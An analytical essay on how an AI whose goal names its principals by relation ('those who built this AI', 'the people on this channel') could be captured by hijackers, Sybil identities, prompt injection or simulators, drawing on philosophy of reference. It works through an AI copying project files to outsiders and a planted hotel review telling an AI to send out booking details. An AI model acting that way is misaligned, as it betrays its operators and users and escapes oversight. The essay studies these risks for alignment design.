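# How simulators or rival candidates could capture an AI's definition of the people it serves

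## Defining whom an AI serves by their relation to it

One family of proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, gives an AI a goal without stating what the goal contains. The designers tell the AI how to identify certain people, and the AI has to work out what those people want, or would want after more thought, and do it. The instruction might read "serve the beings who built this AI" or "serve the people on this channel". Whom such a phrase refers to depends on which world the AI is in and where it is in that world, and the AI can be mistaken or unsure about both. So a party that can influence who fits the phrase, or what the AI believes about its surroundings, may be able to influence whom the AI serves.

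### Why designers would leave the goal open

Goals easily go wrong when designers write them down directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, gave two examples in his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI that learns to make humans smile may acquire a goal that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI built around a "reward button", which users press when it pleases them, may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers that represent total reward. More careful wording only partly solves this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes what the target should be from what people want, and adds that the target changes over time. People's behaviour gives incomplete evidence of their intentions, so designers would have trouble specifying the target even after they had settled on what kind it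 should be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had had to program a superintelligence, given that their own values would have led them to ask for glorious deaths in battle.

The article's answer is extrapolated volition, which means doing what a person would want if they were better placed to judge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, someone who brings the lemonade is acting on what the friend would ask for if they knew what was there. Yudkowsky also imagines people who have considered more arguments and know themselves better. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extrapolates the wishes of all living humans and has the AI act where they agree. Arbital presents CEV as a target for an extremely advanced AI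 whose makers can align it very reliably, and advises against it for a first attempt. *Position* (2026), which proposes a fixed floor of standards such as honesty and accuracy, points out that CEV still requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

### Pointers and their alternatives

An AI needs some way to identify the people it serves, whether it is to follow their present wishes or their extrapolated ones. A pointer is a description in an AI's goal that picks out whom to serve by their relation to the AI. "The beings who built this AI" is a pointer by origin. "The people on this channel", meaning whoever causes certain inputs, is a pointer by channel. An article on LessWrong, a discussion forum and wiki, describes a design that uses a pointer by channel, called DWIM for "do what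 I mean". The AI identifies "programmers" in its environment as the cause of the keystrokes it senses, builds a model of them, and cares about what they really wanted it to do. The inputs matter only as evidence about the programmers. A pointer's referent is the being or group it picks out in a given world, and a candidate is any being or system that could count as the referent.

Some proposals that look more universal also contain pointers. Arbital discusses the worry that most of humanity might endorse something monstrous, even on reflection. As a safeguard, it suggests giving extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to the AI project, weighted by their contribution, an up-or-down vote on the result for humanity. "The people who contributed to the project" is a pointer by origin, and this scheme gives the people it picks out a veto over everyone else.

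A designer could avoid pointers by listing names, such as "serve Ana Ruiz and Tom Okafor". The AI would still need some account of who bears those names, but who Ana Ruiz is doesn't depend on where the AI is. However, the designers must know in advance everyone who ought to be on the list. A biological description, such as "members of the species *Homo sapiens*", covers everybody at once and also doesn't mention the AI. It may cover too many people, since it includes any humans the AI believes to exist, however remote.

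The designer could also leave people out of the definition and store a set of values. This comes closest to how developers shape present language models, where human annotators compare outputs and the developers train the model towards the preferred ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that such a model keeps optimising for preferences recorded when the data was collected, while its users and the world change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form their preferences partly through dealing with the system, so a snapshot can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Stored values do have the advantage that a stranger who sits down at the keyboard does not become the person whose values count. A pointer lacks this protection, but its goal can change with the people it picks out.

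### A fixed rule with a changing referent

Philosophers of language call a word indexical if what it refers to can shift from one context to another, as with "I", "this" and "here". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* gives the example of Mary and John both saying "I am a philosopher". They use the same sentence, but each makes a claim about themselves, so one claim may be true while the other is false.

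Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, distinguished two kinds of meaning for words like "I" and "here". A word's character is its fixed rule of use, such as the rule that "I" refers to the speaker or writer. Its content is what that rule picks out in a particular context. When Mary says "I", the content is Mary. Every competent speaker knows the character of "here", but Kaplan notes that someone may use the word on two occasions without recognising that the place is the same. Similarly, an AI with a pointer in its goal can understand "the beings who built this AI" without knowing who they are.

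The referent of that phrase can vary in two ways, because "this AI" is indexical and "the beings who built" it is an ordinary description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "the person who invented bifocals" has the same content whoever says it, but picks out different individuals in different possible worlds, because different people invent bifocals in them. By contrast, "I", once Mary has said it, picks out Mary in every world. A pointer by origin can therefore change its referent because the AI is a different one of several machines, or because the same machine has different makers.

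Designers could use "dthat", a word Kaplan invented to turn a description into a term for the object that the description picks out in the speaker's actual context. "Dthat [the people who built this AI]" would refer to those same people even when the AI considers what would have happened if somebody else had built it. The AI could not then change whom it serves merely by reasoning about a world with other makers. But it would still have to find out whom the description picks out in its actual context, and dthat does not reduce its uncertainty about that.

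In Kaplan's example of an answering machine that announces "I am not here now", "now" refers to the time of playback, not the time of recording. A pointer by channel is similar. Designers write "the people on this channel" into a goal once, with particular colleagues in mind, and the AI applies it each time it acts. If the phrase works like the recorded "now", it refers to whoever is on the channel at that moment.

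### Weighing several worlds

An environment hypothesis is a complete account of the world the AI is in, including the AI's location in it. The location is needed because the AI is part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with traditional models of rational action, which treat an agent as if it were outside its environment. Two hypotheses could agree about every object in the universe and differ only about which of two identical machines is the AI. The AI gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability the hypothesis assigned to the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a formal version in which the hypotheses are computer programs and the agent has a prior belief that each program is a true model of its environment. The best-known agent of this type, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is not computable,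 so a real system could at most approximate it.

Put together with a pointer, this gives a rule for choosing actions. Let e be the AI's evidence, h an environment hypothesis, r(h) the referent of the pointer in h, and V_r(h)(a, h) the value which that referent would place on the AI's taking action a in h. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = sum over h of P(h|e) × V_r(h)(a, h)

and the AI takes the action for which the total is highest. The rule has published relatives. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. In the formula above, the uncertainty about values comes in through uncertainty about the world, since each world supplies its own people to satisfy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sketched something closer in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He would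 define the utility of a world as how good "I" would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, and have the AI maximise the expectation of that. A human reader knows who "I" is. An AI would need telling, and Christiano has elsewhere tried to do it with recorded data about a particular person.

Some invented numbers show how the rule behaves. Suppose an AI with a pointer by channel has two hypotheses. In h1, the keystrokes it receives come from the engineers at the firm that runs it. In h2, they come from outsiders who have taken over the line. The AI starts with a probability of 0.99 for h1 and 0.01 for h2. Then somebody logs in from an unfamiliar address in the middle of the night, which has a probability of 0.02 under h1 and 0.5 under h2. Multiplying gives 0.0198 and 0.005, which rescale to about 0.8 for h1 and 0.2 for h2. The AI can carry on with the engineers' project or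 copy the project's files to an outside server.

| Action | Value to engineers in h1 (probability 0.8) | Value to outsiders in h2 (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Copy the files out | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The AI copies the files out, even though it thinks the engineers are four times as likely to be the ones typing. With these values, it copies them whenever the probability of h2 is above one in six.

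This result depends heavily on the 50. The formula does not specify how to compare the strength of one group's wishes with another's, and if the AI uses the raw numbers, candidates with extreme wishes gain influence out of proportion to their probability. *Model-based Utility Functions* restricts utilities to the range from 0 to 1. If the AI rescaled each group's values to fill that range, carrying on would score 0.8 and copying the files 0.2, and the outsiders would need a probability above one half to prevail. That seems safer in this case, but the designers would have to choose and defend this rescaling, because "serve the people on this channel" does not specify it.

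The formula also assumes that each hypothesis contains exactly one referent. Kaplan lists ways in which a pointing gesture can fail. The speaker may be hallucinating and pointing at nothing, may be pointing at the wrong kind of thing, or may say "that vine" while pointing at two vines that have grown together. Pointers can presumably fail in the same ways. If nobody fits, the AI has no values to put into that term of the sum, and somebody has to decide what to use instead. The theory of AIXI has a comparable gap. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) considers hypotheses that predict the AI's history only up to some point. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that total ignorance is an equally natural interpretation, and the two interpretations can lead to different expected utilities.

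### Capture

Capture is a change in whom the AI serves, caused by a party who alters which candidate fits the pointer or which environment hypothesis the AI finds most probable. An AI that misidentifies its makers through bad luck has made a mistake but has not been captured. Persuading the engineers to want something different is not capture either, whether someone else or the AI does it, because the AI still serves the same people and the interference is with their values, V. *Constructive Alignment* warns of the case where the AI does the persuading, with systems that win compliance by shaping what people come to want.

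One way for outsiders to capture the AI's definition is to change the facts so that they fit it. In the example, they take over the channel and become the people on it. If the pointer instead identifies people by origin, the same outsiders might retrain the AI and claim to be among its builders. The AI's beliefs can be accurate throughout. It notices that someone new fits the description, and its goal is to serve whoever does.

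The other way to capture the definition is to change P(h|e), the AI's beliefs about which world it is in. Even while the engineers are at their desks as usual, someone could forge evidence that the keystrokes come from elsewhere. A party could also try to make the AI doubt that it is in the engineers' world at all. For example, a simulator, meaning an agent that runs a computation containing an AI with the same evidence, might give the AI grounds for thinking that its inputs come from the simulator. Yudkowsky has warned that a superintelligence too far away for any ordinary contact might attempt this by simulating many copies of the AI. On the raw values in the example, such a party would only have to raise the probability of its own world to a little over one in six.

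## When several people or systems fit the description

The formula for expected utility put one referent, r(h), into each environment hypothesis, but real histories seldom contain just one. An AI could know every fact about how it came to exist and who typed each message it received, and still be unable to tell who "the beings who built this AI" are, because several candidates fit the words about equally well. More evidence would not help, as it could when the AI wondered whether engineers or outsiders were typing, because that question had one true answer.

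### Who built this AI?

A natural test for having built something is counterfactual. A party counts as a builder if, without that party, this AI would not exist. For a language model at a large company, the test gives roughly these results:

| Candidate | If the whole group had been missing | If one member had been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | No model | A similar model, because colleagues could cover |
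| Executives | Probably no project | A similar model, unless that person had overruled the rest |
| Investors | No money for training | A similar model, if others would have paid |
| Chip makers | No model on this scale | A later or smaller model, if the missing firm dominated the market |
| Authors of the training text | No model | Almost exactly the same model |
| Earlier AI models | A similar model, probably later | A similar model, if another AI could do the same work |

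The test lets in too many candidates when applied to groups. Nearly every row passes, and so would the inventors of the transistor and the engineers' grandparents. Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. That question alone would make almost everybody liable, so courts also require the act to be a "proximate" cause.

The test includes too few people when it is applied to individuals. Suppose two investors each offer to pay for the whole training run, and the company takes half from each. If either had withdrawn, the other would have covered the full cost, so neither was necessary, even though together they paid for everything. Philosophers of causation have discussed cases like this for decades without agreeing on how to fix the problem.

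The results also depend on what "this AI" means. Training usually starts from random numbers and uses the text in shuffled order, so a small change early on can leave the model with different weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If different weights make a different AI, then a technician who restarted a failed machine was necessary for this one, and so perhaps was the author of a single forum post in the training text. If any model with the same name and similar abilities would be the same AI, hardly any individual was necessary. The phrase "the beings who built this AI" doesn't specify which standard applies, so depending on the one the AI adopts, its builders could be almost nobody or a large share of the people who have written on the internet.

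### AI systems among the builders

A few years ago a designer could have ignored the last row of the table. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more for a broader count that includes scripts and experimental code.

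Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* extends the accounting from code to all research and development. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. On the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, an AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction for more than 90% of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* defines full autonomy as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution with no human involved.

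We can't tell from either percentage who built a particular model. Much of the merged code has nothing to do with training. In April 2026, for instance, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors in the interface that customers' software uses to reach the model. People also still choose most of the goals. Anthropic describes a project in which Claude-powered agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company from outside. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

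So the answer depends on what counts as building. People say that an architect built a house and also that the bricklayers did. If building an AI means doing the work, Claude is already among the builders of Anthropic's systems, but if it means deciding what to make, the builders are still human. The word "beings" doesn't clearly exclude Claude either.

This matters most when one model helps to make the next. Suppose a company tells a new model to serve the beings who built it, and the new model counts its predecessor among them. It then gives weight to the predecessor's goals. That may be harmless if the predecessor's only goals are those of its human makers. But if training left the predecessor with an unintended goal, the new model has a reason to promote that goal, even if the company has since found a training method that avoids the fault. Anthropic worries that rare cases of misalignment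 could compound as models build their successors, and a pointer by origin would add another way for this to happen. It would be capture if the predecessor had sought a larger share of the work in order to qualify as a builder, and otherwise an unintended result of the wording.

### Who is on the channel?

Most inputs have several causes, so a pointer by channel can also fit several parties. Suppose a travel agency puts an AI model on its website. The agency is the operator, meaning the business that builds a product on another company's model, and it has written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A request for a hotel in Lisbon arrives from the account of a customer, Tom Okafor. Tom may have typed it himself, or his AI assistant or a thief with his password may have sent it. To answer, the model fetches hotel reviews, and one reviewer has included an instruction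 for any AI reading the review to send the customer's booking details to a certain address. All of this reaches the model as text, some of it caused by the agency, some by the reviewer, and some by Tom, his assistant, or the thief.

AI companies deal with such cases by defining roles and ranking them. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), in the October 2026 version OpenAI writes the document and sets boundaries, developers (including businesses like the travel agency) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

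OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* ranks policies and instructions by authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules at the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that only the Spec contains instructions at the highest level, root. A customer therefore doesn't gain root authority by typing that he works for OpenAI.

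The planted review falls outside the ranking. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, quotes a rule that instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs count by default as information, not orders. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises a later version in which the model also ignores untrusted data by default. The reviewer may have caused much of the model's input, but the rule gives him no authority over the model.

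Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Claude's "principals" are Anthropic, operators and users, the parties whose instructions it should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Operators and users are defined by their role in the conversation, and an AI agent can fill either role, so Tom's assistant could count as the user. Search results and shared documents are not principals. If principals disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official decision-making processes. Anthropic justifies this by saying that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, so the justification rests on legal responsibility rather than on who built the AI or who is typing.

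Identifying people by role works better than identifying them only by channel, because roles settle in advance what the model should do when several parties speak at once. However, different people can still fit the same role. The thief who logs in as Tom takes the user's role, and an intruder who steals the agency's credentials takes the operator's. Anthropic's constitution covers an extreme case, in which somebody steals Claude's weights. If Claude has strong evidence of this, it should withdraw its help and become passive. But Claude can follow this instruction only after noticing the theft, which is likely to be the hard part.

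The model also has to distinguish between texts that arrive together. Security researchers call attacks on this ability prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if a principal had given them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its own adaptive simulated attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser, and said this rate still carried meaningful risk. If each of a hundred planted passages had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would work.

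Prompt injection is the closest thing in current practice to the capture of a pointer by channel, but the match is imperfect. Present models do not compute an expected utility from a stored description of their principals; developers train them towards the behaviour that documents like these describe. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its models do not yet fully live up to the Spec. A successful injection shows that planted text can receive the treatment developers meant to reserve for principals, but not that the model has identified the reviewer as the person it serves.

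### The qua problem

Philosophers met a similar difficulty when explaining how names refer. On the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke made famous in the 1970s, a name refers to a thing because a causal chain connects them, not because the speaker can describe the thing correctly. For example, someone names a cat while looking at it, other people learn the name from that person, and each later use traces back through the chain to that cat.

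Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, in *Language and Reality* (1987), explain why the causal chain is not enough. The person naming the cat is in causal contact with the cat, but also with the side of it that faces them and with the cat as it is during those few seconds. Something has to make the name refer to the whole, lasting animal. Words for kinds have the same problem. A sample tiger is also a mammal and an animal, so pointing at it and introducing a word doesn't determine which of these kinds the word covers. Devitt and Sterelny call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because it is unclear whether the speaker named the thing *as* a tiger or *as* an animal. They solve it by partly giving up the purely causal theory and requiring the speaker to also have in mind a general description, such as "animal", which selects the right kind of thing from everything at the other end of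 the causal link.

A pointer such as "whoever causes the input" is ambiguous in two ways. First, it doesn't single out one cause. When an engineer presses a key, the causes of the resulting input include the electrical switch, her finger, the engineer herself and the manager who asked her to send the message. Second, even if the AI settles on the engineer, it could serve her as a private person or as an employee of the firm. The AI would put different values into the formula in each case, because as an employee she wants the project finished by Friday, while as a private person she would be glad to see it cancelled.

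Designers can apply Devitt and Sterelny's remedy here by adding a description to the pointer, such as "the *person* who typed this, in her capacity as an employee". The AI then needs an accurate concept of a person and of an employee's capacity, and the designers have to trust it to apply those concepts in situations they never considered. Pointers were appealing partly because they left the AI to find such things out. Still, a concept of a person is presumably easier to convey than a complete set of human values, so the pointer keeps some of its advantage.

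Telling the AI to use whichever reading the designers had in mind would not replace the extra wording, because "the designers" is another pointer by origin. Cooperative human listeners look for the intended reading all the time, but the AI would first have to know whether "the designers" includes the executives who approved the goal, or the earlier model that drafted it.

### Five rules for choosing

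Designers could instead add an explicit rule for choosing among the candidates. Five fairly obvious rules are to require that only one candidate fits, take the nearest cause, take the most influential cause, consider only humans, or combine everyone who fits.

An AI could act for someone only when exactly one candidate fits the description. A model built by a team would then serve nobody unless it treated the team as a single candidate, and even then the company and its shareholders would be rival candidates. If the AI identifies the person it serves by a channel, anyone who can get a message through can stop it from acting. The thief could make himself a second candidate by sending one line, and the AI would stop working for Tom even if it believed nothing the thief said. This rule may be acceptable where a mistake would be disastrous and doing nothing does little harm, and Anthropic's instruction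 to become passive after a theft has the same logic. It would be a poor rule for a system that people rely on every day.

Choosing the nearest cause lets the AI settle on one candidate, since one will usually be closer than the others. (Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal contains a more careful rule of this kind.) But the nearest cause is often not a person. The immediate cause of a keystroke signal is the keyboard, and the immediate cause of a message from Tom's assistant is the assistant. If the description is about the AI's origin, the nearest cause might be the earlier model that wrote and launched the training script, and this becomes more likely as AI systems lead more of the work. An attacker can also exploit the rule by intercepting Tom's messages and passing them on with small changes, which makes the attacker a nearer cause than Tom.

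Influence looks like a better guide because it seems to follow responsibility, but there are many ways to measure it. If the AI goes by lines of code, the builder of a system at Anthropic might be Claude. Money would favour the investors, and the knowledge stored in the weights would favour the people who wrote the training text. Even with an agreed measure, the facts may be hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A model working from public sources would know less than METR did about how much AI had contributed to its own development.

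The influence rule has a worse problem when applied to a channel. If the AI measures a candidate's influence by how much the candidate's text changes what the AI does, the hotel reviewer's planted sentence has a lot of influence only if the AI obeys it. A successful injection would therefore make its author the AI's rightful principal. The AI needs to know whom to serve before it acts, so it cannot use the effects of its own obedience to decide.

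Counting only humans excludes earlier models, keyboards and relaying software, but not the thief, the reviewer or an investor. It may also exclude candidates that ought to count. If Tom has sent his AI assistant to book a room, the AI receiving the request should presumably listen to the assistant, but under this rule it would need to trace the request back to Tom. Companies aren't humans either. Where Anthropic's official processes have the final say, the rule would have to replace those processes with particular employees, and we would still need to decide which ones. The restriction works best as a filter alongside another rule. It also requires the AI to tell who is human from the text it receives, which is becoming harder as AI systems write more of that text.

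The last rule, combining all the candidates, has an attractive fairness about it. If n candidates fit the pointer in a hypothesis h, the AI can give each an equal share:

V(a, h) = (1/n) × [V_1(a, h) + V_2(a, h) + … + V_n(a, h)]

Here V_i is the value that candidate i places on the action, again rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, the AI can either carry on with the engineers' project or copy its files to an outside server. Suppose there are four engineers on the channel, and each gives carrying on a value of 1 and copying the files a value of 0. An outsider with the opposite values gets onto the channel under one name. Carrying on then scores 4/5 and copying scores 1/5, so the engineers prevail. But if the outsider joins under m names, copying scores m/(4 + m), which is more than one half once m reaches five. He can therefore prevail by using five accounts, without a better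 argument or stronger wishes.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and it threatens any system that counts identities but can't check who is behind them. With AI systems, the identities need not be fake. Raj reports that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. If a later model counted each of them as a builder with an equal share, any preference the agents had in common would outweigh the wishes of a human staff of, say, 5,000 by six to one. Nobody would have planned this, because the company would have started more agents only to handle more work.

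The problem remains if the AI, instead of averaging the wishes of all n candidates, supposes that only one of them is the true referent and considers each equally likely. Each candidate's values still have a weight of 1/n in the expected utility, so the totals do not change.

Weighting candidates by contribution, as in Arbital's suggested vote among contributors to an AI project, does better at first because a party gains nothing by splitting one contribution among a thousand copies. But the AI then has to measure contributions, which brings back the trouble with influence. The AI could instead give one share to each independent party, however many accounts or agents it controls. It would then have to find out who controls whom, which an attacker who is multiplying candidates has every reason to hide. Merging candidates with identical wishes is easier to carry out but also easier to defeat,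 since the attacker can make each copy want something slightly different while all of them agree about the files.

All these repairs try to stop a party from gaining influence just by producing more candidates. On an ordinary channel, an attacker needs another account, or the computing power to run another agent, for each new candidate. The people who built the AI can't increase their own number in a comparable way, and a simulator that counts as a candidate might be able to add more candidates much more easily than someone with five accounts.

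## What the description refers to inside a simulation

A simulator can add candidates only if the beings in a simulation, or the beings running it, fit the description. Suppose an AI is in a simulation. Engineers trained it in what looks to them like an ordinary office, and customers send it messages, but the office and everyone in it are part of a program that somebody else is running. "The beings who built this AI" could then refer to the simulated engineers, the simulators, both or nobody. Similarly, "the people on this channel" could refer to whoever is typing, the simulators, both or nobody.

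### Putnam's brain in a vat

The best-known argument about reference in such a situation is in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. He imagined brains that have always floated in a vat while a computer feeds them the signals that eyes and ears would send. Such a brain would have experiences like ours, but Putnam argued that it could not truly think that it was a brain in a vat.

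Putnam relied on a view of words he had defended with an earlier thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* recounts. Oscar lives on Earth, and his double, Toscar, lives on Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes seems just like water but has a different chemical structure. Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and Toscar's refers to the other liquid, although nothing inside the two men explains the difference. Putnam held that this was already true in 1750, before chemists on either planet had discovered the structures. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, including facts the speaker doesn't know.

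The argument about the vat then runs as follows:

1. A word refers to a thing only if the speaker's use of it has the right kind of causal connection to that thing, directly or through other speakers.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection to the brains and vats outside its simulated surroundings.
3. Its words "brain" and "vat" therefore refer to things in those surroundings, or to whatever in the computer produces them.
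4. When it says "I am a brain in a vat", it claims to be one of those simulated brains in one of those simulated vats, which is false.
5. Someone who isn't in a vat also says something false with this sentence.
6. So nobody can say it truly.

One objection to the second premise is that the brain couldn't say anything without the vat that keeps it alive. Putnam replied that the vat contributes equally to every word the brain uses, so it has no special connection to the word "vat". Another common objection is that if the argument worked, we couldn't know what our own words mean. This would matter for an AI, which has to understand its goal to follow it. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, rejects this objection but also criticizes Putnam's case for the causal theory.

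If Putnam is right, an AI that has always been in a simulation uses "engineer" to refer to simulated engineers and "build" to refer to what they do in their office. The simulators contribute to the AI's use of every word, but they have no special connection to "builder". "The beings who built this AI" would therefore refer to the simulated engineers, and "the people on this channel" would refer to the simulated people who type on it.

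But a pointer is a description, and descriptions can refer to things the speaker has had no contact with. "The first child born in 2200" presumably refers to somebody, even though that child has had no effect on anyone who uses the phrase now. We learned each word's meaning from our surroundings, and together the words pick out someone we could never meet. The AI's pointer could refer to the simulators in the same way, unless "build" or "being" applies only to things in the simulated world.

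### Chalmers on what is real in a simulation

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, has an account of which words are tied to the speaker's world. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), he argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their world. On his view, they have hands and sit on chairs, and the chairs are made of bits. His book *Reality+* (2022) defends the reality of virtual worlds.

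His argument starts from the possibility that physicists might discover a layer of computation beneath electrons and quarks. Nobody would conclude from this that there were no tables, just as nobody did from quantum mechanics. He then adds two principles: any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could be the layer beneath real physics, and it makes no difference how that computation is carried out or whether someone meant it as a simulation. If both hold, living in a simulation means living in a physical world that is made of computation and has creators outside its space and time. People who believe that God made the world already accept something like such creators, and they don't doubt that they have hands.

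Chalmers agrees with Putnam that names and words for natural kinds refer to different things in different worlds. A simulated person's "Tucson" refers to the simulated Tucson, and "hair" to simulated hair. But he argues that other words, such as "friend", "action", "computer" and "cause", are "semantically neutral", meaning that what they mean doesn't depend on the speaker's surroundings. He uses this distinction to answer Putnam. Someone may be unable to say truly "I am a brain in a vat", because "brain" is a word for a biological kind, but they can still say truly that their mind receives its inputs from a computer simulation.

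Chalmers doesn't discuss pointers in an AI's goal, but his distinction affects what they refer to. The phrase "the beings who built this AI" contains no names or biological terms. "Being" is presumably a word for things with minds, and building is an action with a certain effect, so the phrase can cover simulators as easily as engineers. "The humans who built this AI" can't cover simulators, because the AI's word "human" refers to the kind of creature it finds around it. The table applies both views to an AI that has always been in a full simulation, where the engineers have minds and did the training themselves.

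| Wording | If every word is tied to the AI's world | If only names and kind terms are |
|---|---|---|
| The humans who built this AI | Simulated engineers | Simulated engineers |
| The beings who built this AI | Simulated engineers | Simulated engineers, plus the simulators if making a world counts as building what is in it |
| The humans on this channel | Simulated typists | Simulated typists |
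| Whoever causes these inputs | Simulated typists | Simulated typists and simulators |

The condition in the second row probably isn't met in ordinary speech. People who think God created the world still say that a car company built their car. The last row also depends on what the simulators do. If they only keep the program running, they cause the AI's inputs in roughly the way an electricity company causes emails. A simulator who inserts a message is much more plausibly on the channel.

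If computation isn't enough to produce a mind, a question on which Chalmers stays neutral, nobody might fit the description, because simulated engineers would not be beings if "being" means something with a mind. A word tied to the AI's world could still apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article describes a dispute about what would follow if cats turned out to be machines. On one view, a kind term fails to refer when the things people apply it to don't share the structure people assumed. On the other, "cat" would still refer to the same things, and people would have learned something surprising about them. An AI that took the second view could learn that its engineers were programs and still count them as the humans who built it.

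### A copied laboratory

The table also assumes that the engineers' past is real. Suppose instead that simulators obtain a complete record of a real AI company, including the trained model and the brains of its staff, and start a simulation from it. The copied engineers remember building the AI, but they didn't build it, because they have existed only since the simulation started. The simulators didn't build it either, just as someone who photocopies a novel hasn't written it. The best candidates are the original engineers, whose work produced the weights that the simulators copied. They are neither inside the simulation nor running it.

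Chalmers discusses two cases that resemble this one. If someone had moved him into a simulated Las Vegas yesterday, his belief that he is in Las Vegas would be false, because he learned to think about cities in the outside world. His belief that he was born in Sydney would still be true. If someone had instead just created him, complete with memories, in a new simulation, he would be right about the present and wrong about the past. The cases differ because only in the first does he have a real past for his beliefs to be about. A copied model arguably has one too, since its weights came from a real training run. If so, the goal "serve Ana Ruiz" would refer to the Ana Ruiz outside the simulation, not to the simulated copy of her who talks to the AI.

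In this case the AI's two kinds of pointer refer to different people. A pointer by origin picks out the original engineers, who may have died centuries before the simulation began, while a pointer by channel picks out their simulated copies, because they are the ones typing.

The simulators could also have started from an earlier record, made before the company trained the model, and let the copied engineers do the training. In that case, the copied engineers would have built the AI. The two simulations could be identical from Monday onwards, and so give the AI the same evidence, even though different people had built it in each.

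### A laboratory written from scratch

Other simulators could set up physical laws and let a simulated universe run until engineers evolve in it, without copying anything. The engineers would then build the AI in the usual way, and the simulators would have no more specific a role in creating it than in creating anything else in that universe.

A simulator who only wanted an AI with certain evidence would have little reason to go to this trouble. Chalmers describes a method in which the creators simulate a single room and add other places when the subject goes there. This takes less work to start but more to keep consistent. He compares it to *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives in an artificial town populated by actors. An AI in this sort of simulation might never have gone through the training that its engineers remember. The simulators could have trained the model themselves, or chosen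 its weights directly, and then created the engineers with those memories.

Inside a simulation, "the beings who built this AI" refers to the simulators, in the ordinary sense of "built". "The humans who built this AI" refers to nobody, because no one of the kind the AI calls human helped build it. "The people on this channel" refers to whoever decides what to type. If the simulated engineers have minds and choose their own words, the phrase refers to them. If a simulator writes each message and attributes it to an engineer, it refers to the simulator, just as the sender of an email signed with a bank clerk's name is the fraudster who wrote it.

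### Simulators inside simulations

The simulators may be in a simulation too, and so may the beings who run that one. If "built" covers making a world that contains builders, there are candidates for the AI's builder at every level. If there are four levels of simulators above the engineers, and all five levels get an equal share of the AI's concern, the engineers get one fifth. A designer might try to avoid this by having the AI serve only "the ultimate builder", at the top of the series.

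*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that there has to be exactly one. Wolpert treats a universe as a computer plus everything around it. He assumes that an ordinary computer could calculate how the universe changes over time, and that the universe contains a computer that could run any program, with memory that can grow as needed. Using a slightly stronger version of the second assumption, he proves that the universe can simulate itself. For any future time, some program will compute the state of the whole universe at that time, including the computer running the program.

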